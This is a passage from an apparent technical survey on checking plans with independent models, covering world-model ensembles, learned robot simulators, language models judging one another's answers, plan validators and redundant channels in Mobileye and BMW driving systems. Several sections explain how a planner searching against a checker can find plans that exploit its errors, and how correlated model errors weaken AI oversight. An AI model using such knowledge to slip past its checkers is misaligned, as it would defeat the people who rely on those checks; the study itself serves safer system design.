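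Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the ensemble in a published world model for a four-legged robot. Over 100 steps, the ensemble's disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the real error, but it was far too small to match the size of the error. If the ensemble's uncertainty had been correct, the true value would have been within one standard deviation of the prediction about 68% of the time. At 100 steps, this happened only 4.6% of the time.

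One reason is that the five models share most of a network, so they can disagree only about information that the shared part passes on. Another is that the program averages the five predictions after every step and uses the average as the next input for all five models, so small differences between them cannot grow. When Singh let each model continue from its own predictions, the share within one standard deviation rose to 33%. A designer who used the original uncertainty to set a veto, without testing it against real errors, would approve many plans that were much riskier than they seemed.

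Singh used recordings of one robot with one gait and did not train or test a planner, whose search may lead to less familiar situations. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) found that ensemble disagreement ranked errors well only near the training data. This is a serious weakness in a checker, because a planner that exploits its model's errors often does so by moving away from that data.

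### When the search is at fault

Some planners fail because their search misses a good plan that their own model would have scored better than the plans they found. Jia and colleagues tested for this by scoring known solutions with the planner's own model. If the known solution to a problem had a lower predicted cost than every candidate they compared it with, they attributed the failure to the search. Otherwise, they attributed it to the model's scoring.

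On Metaworld, with DINO-WM, they attributed all 67 failures to scoring. But on Push-T, the task with the T-shaped block, they attributed 29 of 34 failures to the search, and on Wall, 19 of 25. The Wall result can be consistent with what Tian and colleagues found, despite the apparent conflict, because a planner can replace a working plan with a failing one that has a lower predicted cost, even if the model would predict a still lower cost for an ideal path. The studies also used different sets of problems.

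The distinction affects which remedy would work. When Jia and colleagues gave the planner four times as many candidates, it solved 70 of 96 Push-T problems instead of 62. On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 problems, but the number solved fell from 45 to 43. A checker could reject some of the bad plans on Push-T, but the planner would still need a wider search to find good ones.

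The cause of failure also depends on the model's quality. Jia and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of the Push-T model and left the planner and the tasks unchanged. Scoring accounted for 22% of the failures at full precision and 80% at six bits.

Short plans and frequent replanning can limit the damage from model errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual rewards on a task in which a planner swings a jointed pendulum upright. It suggests that this is because the planner looks a short way ahead and replans at every step. On Wall, the standard planner replans and stops each search after 10 iterations, before its plans start to get worse. It succeeded 88% of the time without the round-trip check and 89% with it. On the cube task, the check still raised success from 70% to 81%.

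How much replanning helps depends on the task. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), planning only once lowered success in every comparison. But when the choice was between one wide search and several narrow ones, the wide search did better on Push-T (67% against 36%) and the narrow searches did better in a maze (90% against 77%). Replanning lets an agent try again after it ends up on the wrong side of a simulated wall, but it can't undo damage such as the delivery robot breaking the glass door.

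### Judging plans that came from somewhere else

Checking a plan with the same model used to find it is nearly useless after a long search, but that model may still be useful for checking plans that were chosen without it. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CriticJEPA* with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. Their planner used gradient search, which repeatedly changes the actions in the direction that lowers the predicted cost fastest.

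The first 10 steps of this search reduced the robot's real distance from its target, measured in features, from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps, the real distance was 23.4, and the gap between the real and predicted distances had nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

Liu and colleagues then saved 300 simulator states and collected three sets of eight plans for each state. One set came from gradient search, one from actions recorded in similar situations, and one from a separate network trained to propose actions for reaching a given goal. They carried out all the plans and compared the results with the world model's ranking.

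| Source of the plans | Rank correlation between predicted and real results | How often the model picked the best of eight | Average gap between real and predicted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27% | 1.9 |
| Proposal network | 0.28 | 22% | 1.2 |

Random choice would pick the best plan 12.5% of the time, so the model did no better than chance at picking the best searched plan. Part of the difference may arise because each searched plan had already won its own search, so the eight probably had similar predicted costs and were harder to rank. But the large gap in the last column suggests that exploitation also contributed.

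Using the world model to select proposals improved the complete system. The robot reached its goal in 45% of trials with a single proposal at each step, and in 79% when the model was used to select from 100 or more. The original gradient search succeeded in 68%. Using fewer proposals and refining each with five short steps of gradient search raised success to 89%, with about a twenty-sixth of the computing the original search needed.

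The proposal network learned from the same recordings as the world model, so the two could easily fail in the same situations. But the network had not searched for plans that the world model overrates, which makes the world model's judgement more reliable. This isn't always enough. Jia and colleagues had a world model choose among 30 recorded plans for each of 168 new Metaworld problems. At least one plan worked for 95% of the problems, but the model's choice worked for only 50% or 52%, depending on the model, compared with 45% for a random choice. Averaging the 30 plans without using the model solved 127 of the 168 problems, whereas the model's choice solved at most 87. Even when the plans weren't found by searching the world model, it can choose well among them only if its errors are smaller than the real differences between the plans.

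### Learned simulators as judges of robot policies

A more independent arrangement uses one learned system to act and another to predict the results. In robotics, the system that acts is called a policy, and it is often a neural network that chooses the robot's next movements based on camera images and an instruction. A learned simulator can generate video of what would follow from those movements. The policy then uses that video to choose the next movements, and the cycle repeats. Robotics teams use such simulators to compare policies without running every test on a real robot.

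*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by a team at Google DeepMind, reports one of the larger comparisons between a world model's predictions and real trials. The team adapted Veo, a video generation model, to simulate a two-armed robot and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies on five tasks. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the policies well but underestimated their success rates. The team also tested one policy in scenes with a new background, a new object to pick up or a distracting toy. Across these conditions, the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

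The simulator also exposed dangerous behaviour. The robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly. It also followed an instruction to close a laptop while scissors were lying on it. The team reproduced these failures with real props. But the simulator also made errors, such as a video in which a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

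The policies and the simulator, Veo, were only partly independent. The policies learned from movements people demonstrated by remote control, while Veo learned first from a much broader collection of video and then from robot data. Google's Gemini models also captioned Veo's training videos, and the policies belong to the Gemini Robotics family.

Newer papers report even closer agreement. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world ranking of eight policies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies over 540 evaluations. In both, a language model judged whether the generated videos showed success, which adds another possible source of error.

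A high correlation can hide large errors. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares two learned simulators with a conventional one, using eight policies with success rates from 29% to 85%. The weaker simulator had a correlation of 0.91 but underrated the best policy by 18 percentage points. *PrimeSim*'s own simulator ranked all eight correctly and was wrong by 2.8 points on average.

It also matters whether a simulator overestimates or underestimates a robot's success. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), scores were slightly higher in the simulator than in reality. *DreamTrue* (2026) identifies one cause of such overestimates in earlier simulators, which sometimes showed a successful grasp when the robot had missed the object. A checker with this fault would approve bad plans, whereas Veo's underestimates would be more likely to cause false alarms.

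These studies mostly measure how well a simulator predicts average success, but a checker that can veto plans has to judge each one individually. Suppose a policy succeeds in 60 of 100 trials. A simulator could also predict 60 successes while wrongly approving 20 of the 40 failures and wrongly rejecting 20 of the 60 successes. It would work well for comparing policies, but as a checker it would miss half the bad plans.

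A planner also has to act on the checker's judgement. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) treats ignoring an accurate warning and misestimating uncertainty as separate failures. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested AI agents that could try out actions in an exact copy of their environment before acting. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake and pushing boxes on a grid. The copy made no prediction errors, but most of the agents did slightly worse on average when they had access to it. Only GPT-5 and its smaller version improved. Across these and other tasks, some agents used simulation less than 1% of the time. More recent agents may do better, but the result is a reason to build a veto into the system instead of letting the planner decide whether to consult the checker.

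### Searching against the checker

The round-trip check adds a penalty to the planner's score in every iteration rather than vetoing plans, so the planner searches for plans that satisfy both the world model and the inverse model. Over time, it might find plans that exploit errors in both.

Tian and colleagues' results on Wall are consistent with this. When they doubled the search from 30 to 60 iterations, success with the check fell from 76% to 65%, still much better than the 28% without the check. Success hardly changed on the other two tasks, going from 79% to 82% on the cube task and from 81% to 80% on TwoRoom. Tripling the number of candidates instead of the iterations did no clear harm on any task. Tian and colleagues didn't establish why the longer search did worse on Wall, so exploitation of the inverse model is only a possible explanation.

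The experiments with a single model as the judge show a similar pattern. In the maze, Liu and colleagues varied the number of gradient steps applied to each proposal before the final choice. Success rose from 84% with no steps to 95% with two, then fell to 91% with ten or twenty, even though they had added a penalty for moving far from the original proposal.

Jia and colleagues found that the effect of giving a model more plans to choose from depended on how well it ranked them. More plans raised success from 47% to 63% on the Metaworld problems where the model ranked plans best, but lowered it from 42% to 32% where the model ranked them worst.

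A planner whose score includes the checker's judgement may find plans that fool the checker. Something similar has happened in image recognition, where researchers built detectors for adversarial images, which are images altered to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten of these detectors by designing new images that fooled the detector as well as the classifier. Unlike them, the planner is not trying to deceive anyone and is only looking for a good score.

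Including the checker in the search makes the planner's choice depend less on either model's errors, but the checker can then no longer give an unbiased estimate of the result. In the earlier example of 100 equally good delivery routes, the planner's prediction for the winning route was about 25 seconds too optimistic, while a checker with unrelated errors was correct on average. If the planner instead searches for the route with the best average of the two predictions, the selection formula implies that both predictions for the chosen route will be about 18 seconds too optimistic.

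A designer who wants both benefits could use one checker in the search and keep another for a final veto. The second checker would need to make different errors from the first, and the designer would have to allow the planner only a few attempts to pass it.

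## Experiments with language models that check one another

Many AI agents now use a language model to write a plan in words or code, and some use a second language model to judge the plan before anyone acts on it. Both models predict consequences from what they learned from text, which serves as their world model. Suppose a language model plans to send the delivery robot to the office building at half past five and have the receptionist sign for the parcel. In most of the text it learned from, reception desks stay open until six, but this one closes at five. If the checker learned from much the same text, it will probably also expect a receptionist to be there at half past five.

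Researchers mostly use questions with known answers, rather than plans, to measure how often language models make the same errors. The results show how much the models' knowledge and standards of judgement overlap, but they don't measure the effect of a planner's search.

### How often two models give the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 language models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so models that chose among them at random would agree a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

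Suppose the planner's model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and the checker's model also gets 10 of those 20 wrong. The checker rejects any answer that differs from its own, so it catches the 10 errors where its own answer is right, plus any of the other 10 where the two models give different wrong answers. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the checker misses six errors. If they do so for a third of those questions, it misses about three.

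Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company to grade the other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they had also given. They underrated more accurate models because they rejected correct answers to questions they had got wrong. A plan checker that made the same errors would approve bad plans and reject good ones.

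When two models both answered a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate models. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average did so about 13 percentage points more often than two models of average accuracy. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. On the other leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy added 5 points, while a shared company or basic architecture added 7 or 8.

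Part of this overlap may come from the questions. The chance figures assume that all wrong options are equally tempting, but people who write multiple-choice questions often include one that looks right, and two unrelated test-takers would both tend to pick it. Answer keys can also be wrong, in which case two models that both give the correct answer are counted as making the same error. Questions with wrong keys would make up a larger share of a strong model's recorded errors than of a weak one's, so they could partly explain why the overlap increases with accuracy.

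Neither explanation accounts for the pairs of models whose wrong answers matched most often. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between them. If a designer used one as the planner and the other as the checker, the check might be little better than having the planner's model check its own plans.

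Agreement on joint errors doesn't show how often two models are wrong together in the first place. A measure called error consistency does. It is

κ = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

where A is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, and A₀ is the share expected if their errors were independent. If the models are right with probabilities p and q, then A₀ = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). A κ of 0 means that the errors coincide only as often as the models' accuracy predicts, and a κ of 1 means that the models fail on exactly the same questions.

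For example, if two models are each right on 80% of questions and their errors are independent, they should match (both right or both wrong) on 68%. If they match on 84%, κ is 0.5. When both models have the same error rate e, the checker's model is also wrong on a share e + κ(1 − e) of the planner's errors. In this example that share is 60%, three times the 20% expected under independence.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues developed a related measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). According to Kim and colleagues, it also adjusts for accuracy, but it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its final choice. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that models acting as judges favour models that resemble them.

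### Self-checks and checks by another model

Both of these studies compared models that had answered the same questions separately. A checker, however, usually sees the planner's answer before judging it, which might help it find an error or lead it to accept one. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 37 models on nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku puzzles to science questions. One model attempted a problem, and another judged whether its solution was correct.

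They measured the benefit with a quantity called verifier gain:

verifier gain = (share of accepted answers that are correct) − (share of all answers that are correct).

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems. One checker accepts 54 of the correct answers and 20 of the 40 wrong ones, so 73% of the answers it accepts (54 of 74) are correct. Its verifier gain is 13 percentage points, the increase over the model's original 60%. Another checker accepts the same 54 correct answers but only 10 wrong ones, for a gain of 24 points. A checker that accepts everything has a gain of zero.

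Verifier gain estimates how much a system would improve if it kept producing new answers until the checker accepted one. Lu and colleagues ran such a system with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts per problem, and found that verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well. But it can overestimate the improvement on a single hard problem if the solver gives only wrong answers and the checker eventually accepts one.

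Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, somewhat larger when it checked those of another model in its family (a series of related models of different sizes), and largest when it checked those of a model from a different family. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Family labels are only a rough guide to independence, since Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 count as different families in the study although the same company developed both.

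Lu and colleagues therefore measured how similar the models' written solutions were. Among pairs from different families, the checker accepted more wrong answers and the gain was smaller when the solutions were more similar. One would expect this if a checker tends to accept reasoning that resembles its own.

Strong models may also gain little from a separate self-check because they already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from two older model families, which gained more from a self-check.

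Earlier research had cast doubt on self-checks. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues in which models reviewed their own answers without new information. The models changed right answers to wrong ones at least as often as they corrected wrong ones. A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues found that correction works when reliable outside feedback is available, or when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

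Asking the same model several times helps a little. In a fact-checking test by Pavlíček and colleagues, a small model was right about 186 of 300 claims when asked once, and about 196 when it read the evidence five times in different orders and took a vote. The vote got mostly the same claims wrong as the single answer (error consistency 0.83). In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that most of the benefit of voting came from the first three to five votes.

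The benefit of a second model also depends on the task. Lu and colleagues found larger gains for logic and mathematics than for questions that depend on factual knowledge. Someone who couldn't solve a Sudoku can still check a completed one by looking for repeated numbers. To check a fact, however, a model needs the relevant information. In the parcel example, a second language model might well detect that the planned journey takes longer than the time allowed, but it is much less likely to detect that this particular reception desk closes at five.

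### Two conflicting results from 2026

Peng and colleagues tested language models on 2,458 yes-or-no judgements of whether a long research report, or the record of a coding agent's work, met one written requirement. The errors of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, overlapped by only 16% on the research reports and 21% on the coding records. Peng and colleagues concluded that failures depend more on the particular model than on how hard the requirement is to judge.

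The fact-checking study suggests the opposite. Pavlíček and colleagues gave every model the same evidence about each claim and asked whether the claim was supported, refuted, subject to conflicting evidence or impossible to decide. Error consistency was higher between Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, which come from different companies, than between two sizes of Qwen (0.78 versus 0.52).

The studies used different measures, so the table below converts their results to common ones. The figures for Peng and colleagues are approximate. They are based on interpreting overlap as the number of errors both models make divided by the number that at least one makes, and on error rates estimated from balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to requirements that the work met and those it didn't.

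| | Research reports (Peng and colleagues) | Coding records (Peng and colleagues) | Fact-checking, Qwen 27B and Gemma 31B (Pavlíček and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each model | 7% | 13% | 48% |
| Overlap of errors | 16% | 21% | 79% |
| Overlap expected if errors were independent | 4% | 7% | 31% |
| Share of one model's errors that the other also gets wrong | 28% | 34% | 88% |
| Error consistency | About 0.2 | About 0.2 | 0.78 |

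The choice of measure therefore explains only a small part of the conflict. An overlap of 16% is about four times what would be expected if the models' errors were independent, so the leading models share errors, but far fewer than the two models in the fact-checking test.

Differences in the models' strength aren't an obvious explanation either. Kim and colleagues found more overlap among more accurate models, so the leading models should have shared more errors, not fewer. However, Pavlíček and colleagues ran their models at reduced numerical precision and without step-by-step reasoning, which may have made the errors more alike.

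A more likely explanation is that the two fact-checking models applied the same strict standard of proof. "Not enough information" was the correct answer for only 45 of the 300 claims, but Qwen 27B gave it for 151 and Gemma for about 140. Both models were wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

One claim said that two named men had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men. Qwen 27B and Gemma both answered that there wasn't enough information, while a smaller Qwen model and the human fact-checkers accepted the claim. The instructions asked for evidence of the whole claim, so the larger models arguably followed them more exactly than the fact-checkers did. Much of the 0.78 may therefore reflect a shared reading of the instructions rather than shared factual errors.

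In Peng and colleagues' coding test, by contrast, the models applied different standards. GPT-5.4 was strict, often treating optional steps as compulsory, while the other two were more permissive and sometimes overlooked missing steps. A strict judge errs mostly by rejecting good work and a permissive one by accepting bad work, so their errors rarely coincide, as with the reactor protection programs that had opposite faults. Peng and colleagues also removed ambiguous requirements, which probably excluded some cases where every model would have disagreed with the human label.

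The wording of the instructions can change how strictly a model judges. When Peng and colleagues told the models to require explicit and complete evidence, Qwen 3.5 27B scored 11.8 points higher on the coding records, while Kimi K2.6, a stronger model, scored 9.2 points lower. Running the three leading models on the fact-checking claims, with both strict and lenient instructions, would help show how much of the conflict comes from the task.

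When a checker can veto plans, a bad plan can get through if both models approve it, whereas a shared refusal to decide causes at worst a false alarm. The high error consistency in the fact-checking test came mostly from refusals, so the figure of 0.78 overstates the safety concern. The low overlap in the other test is less reassuring than it looks, because it doesn't measure how often two models accepted the same bad work.

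### Choosing a checker by its errors

Pavlíček and colleagues also tested whether a checker from another model family improves a complete system, which they call a Tribunal. Two language-model roles propose findings about a claim, each with a quotation from the evidence. A program checks that the quotations are genuine. An auditor, either another language model or another copy of the same one, then judges what each quotation establishes without being told what the proposer said it showed. If enough findings survive, the program issues a verdict, which can replace the verdict of a single model that read the same evidence.

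Using Gemma as the auditor instead of Qwen 27B didn't make the Tribunal more independent. The Tribunal's verdicts on claims that Qwen 27B had got wrong on its own were also wrong in 24 of 52 cases (46%) with the Qwen auditor and 32 of 59 (54%) with Gemma. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support using an auditor from a different model family.

The largest improvement came when Qwen 9B audited findings proposed by the larger Qwen 27B. Replacing Qwen 27B's own verdicts with the Tribunal's raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and the error consistency between the two sets of verdicts was only 0.34. When Qwen 9B filled every role, replacing its own verdicts with the Tribunal's raised accuracy by 3 points, and the error consistency was 0.65. Qwen 9B reached a decision more often, which made up for Qwen 27B withholding one too often. But the two models together were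 right about 186 claims, the same number as Qwen 9B alone.

This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that the similarity of two models' solutions matters, but not with the idea that using a checker from a different model family is enough. An engineer could measure the error consistency of several possible checkers on past plans before choosing one. The test would have to count wrong approvals separately from false alarms, because a checker that simply approves more plans can also have low error consistency with a cautious planner.

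A different kind of model doesn't guarantee different errors either. "Decision models" return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two of them, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on about 5,000 judgements of essays, chatbot replies and other writing.

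They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of graded judgements and looked at how the three language models had judged the same items. The models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 cases (96%). The expected rate was 50%, based on how often each model gave that answer to other items with the same criterion and human label. The models repeated 87% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 48%. More expensive language models repeated 95% of Jev's confident errors and 80% of the Decider's.

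This overlap limits cascades, a common way to save money in which a cheap model decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a more capable model. The cheap model's confident errors never reach the capable model, which would have repeated most of them here anyway. With the cheaper language models as the second stage, the best cascade was only 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single model, even when Rao and Callison-Burch chose the confidence threshold with hindsight. Many cascades still cut costs by more than half.

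Some of these shared errors may not be misjudgments of the work. On the sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters had disagreed about. The models also received rewritten criteria instead of the raters' instructions, so they may all have lacked the same convention, such as what counts as a top mark. An omission from the specification caused similar shared faults in the N-version experiments.

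The decision models may also be less different than their design suggests. Perplexity built the Decider by further training a Qwen language model. Its training code uses an OpenAI model to label some examples, and that model is closely related to one of the judges in the study. TypeSafe hasn't disclosed what data Jev learned from.

### Plan validators

Some checkers are plan validators, programs that test a plan without using a language model. A validator relies on a domain model, a written list of the possible actions with each action's required conditions and effects. It starts from a description of the current situation. For each step, it checks that the required conditions hold and then updates the description with the effects. At the end, it checks that the plan has reached the goal.

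In the parcel example, the domain model might let the robot hand over a parcel only at the desk with a receptionist present. If the desk closes at five according to the description and the robot arrives at 5:30, the validator rejects the plan, however convincing the planner's explanation is. A validator is sound if it never approves a plan that would fail under its domain model.

In the 2024 paper *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued for systems in which a language model proposes plans and external checkers test them. Lu and colleagues later found that self-checks added little in strong models and that checking helped most on tasks with clear rules, which is consistent with part of this argument. But they also found that another language model can be a useful checker, so it could be a possible substitute for a domain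 model where nobody has written one.

A validator's independence comes from its domain model, so errors in that model can undo its advantage. The table below gives some examples.

| Error in the domain model | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | After five, the front door opens only with a staff badge | The validator approves a plan that leaves the robot outside |
| Missing effect | Opening the side door at night sets off an alarm | The validator approves a plan that sets off the alarm |
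| Wrong starting fact | The description says that the desk is open until six | The validator approves a delivery to an empty desk |
| Unnecessary condition | The rules say that only a person can call the lift, but the robot can do so by radio | The validator rejects a plan that would work |

These errors, or blind spots, will often differ from the planner's, because an engineer who knows the building may remember the staff badge. But if the engineer asks a language model to write the rules, the planner and the validator may share an error, such as treating the desk as open until six.

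A program's check can also be accurate but irrelevant. Pavlíček and colleagues gave their Tribunal some claims without the relevant evidence, to see whether it would decline to decide. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and one of the unrelated passages was about a prank website called React 365. Both proposers quoted that passage as evidence against the claim. The program confirmed that the quotation was genuine, but it had no way to test whether the passage was about the claim. The auditor accepted that the claim came from a prank website, and the Tribunal ruled the claim false.

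### Approving plans only on confirmed facts

Qu (2026), in *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning*, proposes a system that addresses wrong starting facts. It keeps one list of facts it has confirmed by observation and another of predictions from a world model based on language models. The system can use predictions to rule out a plan, but it must rely only on confirmed facts, and conclusions that follow from them by fixed rules, to approve one.

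The system works as follows:

1. A language model proposes several plans and lists the conditions each one requires, such as "the front door is unlocked".
2. For each unknown condition, the world model estimates the probability that it holds and how uncertain this estimate is.
3. If the probability is close to 50% or the uncertainty is high, the system finds out by acting, for example by going to the door and trying it. The result goes on the list of confirmed facts.
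4. Otherwise, the system records the prediction and discards any plan that requires the opposite.
5. A verifier tests the best remaining plan, using only the confirmed facts.

The world model makes each prediction from confirmed facts alone. If it wrongly predicts that the desk is open, it can't use that prediction to predict that a receptionist will be there.

Qu proves that the approved plan will work with probability at least

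1 − (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ),

where εᵢ is the probability that the i-th fact confirmed during planning is wrong. With five such facts, each wrong with a probability of 1%, the plan works at least 95% of the time. This holds even if the observation errors tend to occur together. Errors in the world model don't appear in the formula because they can't get a plan approved. They can still make the system discard a good plan, so the cost of a bad world model is more failures to find a plan.

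Qu tested the system on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks such as cooling an apple and putting it in the microwave. The system completed 98.7% of 134 tasks, compared with 98.3% for the best earlier system. This difference is about half a task, so it is no evidence of an improvement. A more informative comparison is with the same system without its verifier, which had a failure rate of 9% instead of 2% and had to replan about twice as often.

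On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, the system scored 58.6 on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 54.8 for the best earlier system. On familiar tasks, the scores were 61.4 and 60.1. The larger gain on unfamiliar tasks fits the idea that confirming facts helps most where predictions are least reliable, but it comes from one benchmark and one small language model.

The guarantee depends on two assumptions, one of which is that observations are usually correct. If the delivery robot uses a laser scan to confirm that its path is clear, it will record the glass door as open space. The probability of error for that fact is then close to 1, so the formula guarantees nothing.

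The other assumption is that the verifier is sound. Qu acknowledges that in practice some of its inference rules may be too permissive, and suggests tightening or removing a rule that repeatedly leads to errors. In the ALFWorld tests, the success rate rose from 88% to about 98% over three or four rounds in which the system learned from its failures. Failures do no damage in a simulated kitchen, but in a real building the robot might break a door before anyone corrected the faulty rule.

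The language model that proposes a plan also lists the conditions the plan requires. If it lists "the front door is unlocked" but not "a receptionist is present", the system will try the door and never check the desk. The system checks each condition by independent observation, but the planner still influences which conditions it checks. Engineers could reduce this dependence by writing the conditions for common actions separately, as they do for a plan validator, and having the verifier require them even if the planner omits them.

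## Independent checks in road vehicles

A self-driving car has to act within seconds, so its designers must decide in advance what it will do when two models of the road disagree. Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, and BMW have both published accounts of how they handle this. Both companies build several world models from different sensors, but they combine them differently.

### Mobileye's two subsystems

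Many self-driving cars combine data from cameras, radar and lidar into one world model. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) calls such sensors complementary rather than redundant, because the car relies on all of them to build the model. Mobileye's design has two world models, one built from cameras and the other from radar and lidar, and each has to represent everything that matters for driving. The company ran two fleets of test cars, one with only cameras and one with only radar and lidar. In the combined car, the camera subsystem is the main one and the radar-lidar subsystem is the backup.

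Mobileye's rule for choosing between plans is called primary-guardian-fallback. The primary component proposes a path, and the guardian accepts or rejects it. If the guardian rejects it, the car follows the fallback component's path. The car follows a dangerous path only if at least two of the three components are wrong. Either the guardian accepts a dangerous path from the primary, or it rejects the primary's path and the fallback's path is dangerous.

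Both of Mobileye's world models use the same safety rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS assumes the worst behaviour from other drivers within set limits, such as the hardest braking expected from the car ahead, and calculates a safe distance from that rather than predicting what they will do. Mobileye aims for its driving decisions never to cause an accident, but this depends on the limits being right. Suppose the rules assume the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, but an icy road allows only 4. At 20 metres per second, or about 45 miles per hour, the car needs 50 metres to stop instead of 25. If a stationary truck is 40 metres ahead, both subsystems may measure the distance correctly and still approve the car's speed.

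### BMW's three channels

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW developed Personal Pilot L3, a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour while the driver looks away from the road. Its main channel combines all the sensors and takes comfort into account. Three simpler channels, based on camera, radar and lidar, check whether the car is keeping a safe distance. The car switches to a fallback path only if at least two of them detect a violation.

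The paper explains this design with an example in which a car has stopped between two lanes and the vehicle ahead steers around it. If this happens once every 50 hours, BMW's system can fail to respond only about once in 2 million encounters if it is to meet the example's safety target. Confirming such a low rate directly would take about 2 million successful trials. With three channels, each channel can be much less reliable, so engineers need far fewer trials to test it.

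In the example, engineers train the three channels on separate datasets and check the training tools for errors. But all three depend on an estimate of the car's lane from a camera and a map. If that estimate is wrong, the channels could all locate the stopped car correctly but treat it as outside the lane and not brake. For simplicity, Werling and colleagues leave errors in the lane estimate out of the example, so the calculated risk doesn't include them.

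The table below compares what the models share in the two designs. The BMW column describes the simplified design in the paper.

| | Mobileye's two subsystems | BMW's three channels |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Separate | Separate, except for the measurement of the car's own speed |
| Training data | Separate test fleets, though Mobileye doesn't say whether the training data overlap | Separate |
| Maps | One mapping system | One lane estimate, based partly on a map |
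| Safety rules | The same (RSS) | The same rule for safe distances |
| Developer | The same company | The same company |

### Whether failure rates can be multiplied

Mobileye claims that the probability of both subsystems missing a critical object is the product of their separate probabilities of missing it. If their failures are independent, two subsystems that each fail dangerously once in 10,000 hours would fail together about once in 100 million hours, counting each hour as one trial.

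Mobileye's *True Redundancy* uses this reasoning to argue that each subsystem needs only tens of thousands of hours of test data, whereas a car with a single combined world model needs hundreds of millions.

Now suppose that a share β of each subsystem's failures comes from causes that make both fail, such as a wrong assumption about the brakes. If λ is the failure rate of each subsystem, the probability that both fail in a given hour is approximately

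βλ + ((1 − β)λ)².

The first term is the shared causes and the second is coincidence. The table below gives the results for λ = 1/10,000.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both subsystems fail about once in | Failure rate compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million hours | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 million hours | 2 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 million hours | 11 times |
| 1 in 100 | 1 million hours | 100 times |
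| 1 in 10 | 100,000 hours | 1,000 times |

If even one failure in 10,000 has a common cause, the car fails twice as often as the multiplication predicts. If one in 100 does, shared causes account for about 99% of the joint failures, and engineers would gain almost nothing by removing failures that affect only one subsystem. Some scenes may also be hard for both subsystems even without a single common cause, a problem covered by the earlier formulas for coincident failures.

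The table also counts two failures in the same hour as coinciding. If a failure lasts only a few seconds, two unrelated failures in the same hour will rarely overlap, so coincidences would be rarer than in the table and shared causes would make up even more of the total.

Werling and colleagues begin with a similar multiplication. In their example, three sensors each encounter 1,000 pedestrians, and miss none, one and two of them. A standard correction for small samples gives estimated failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car brakes if at least two sensors detect the pedestrian, so it fails with probability

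p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃,

or about 1.1 in 100,000. To get the same estimate by testing the complete system, engineers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many.

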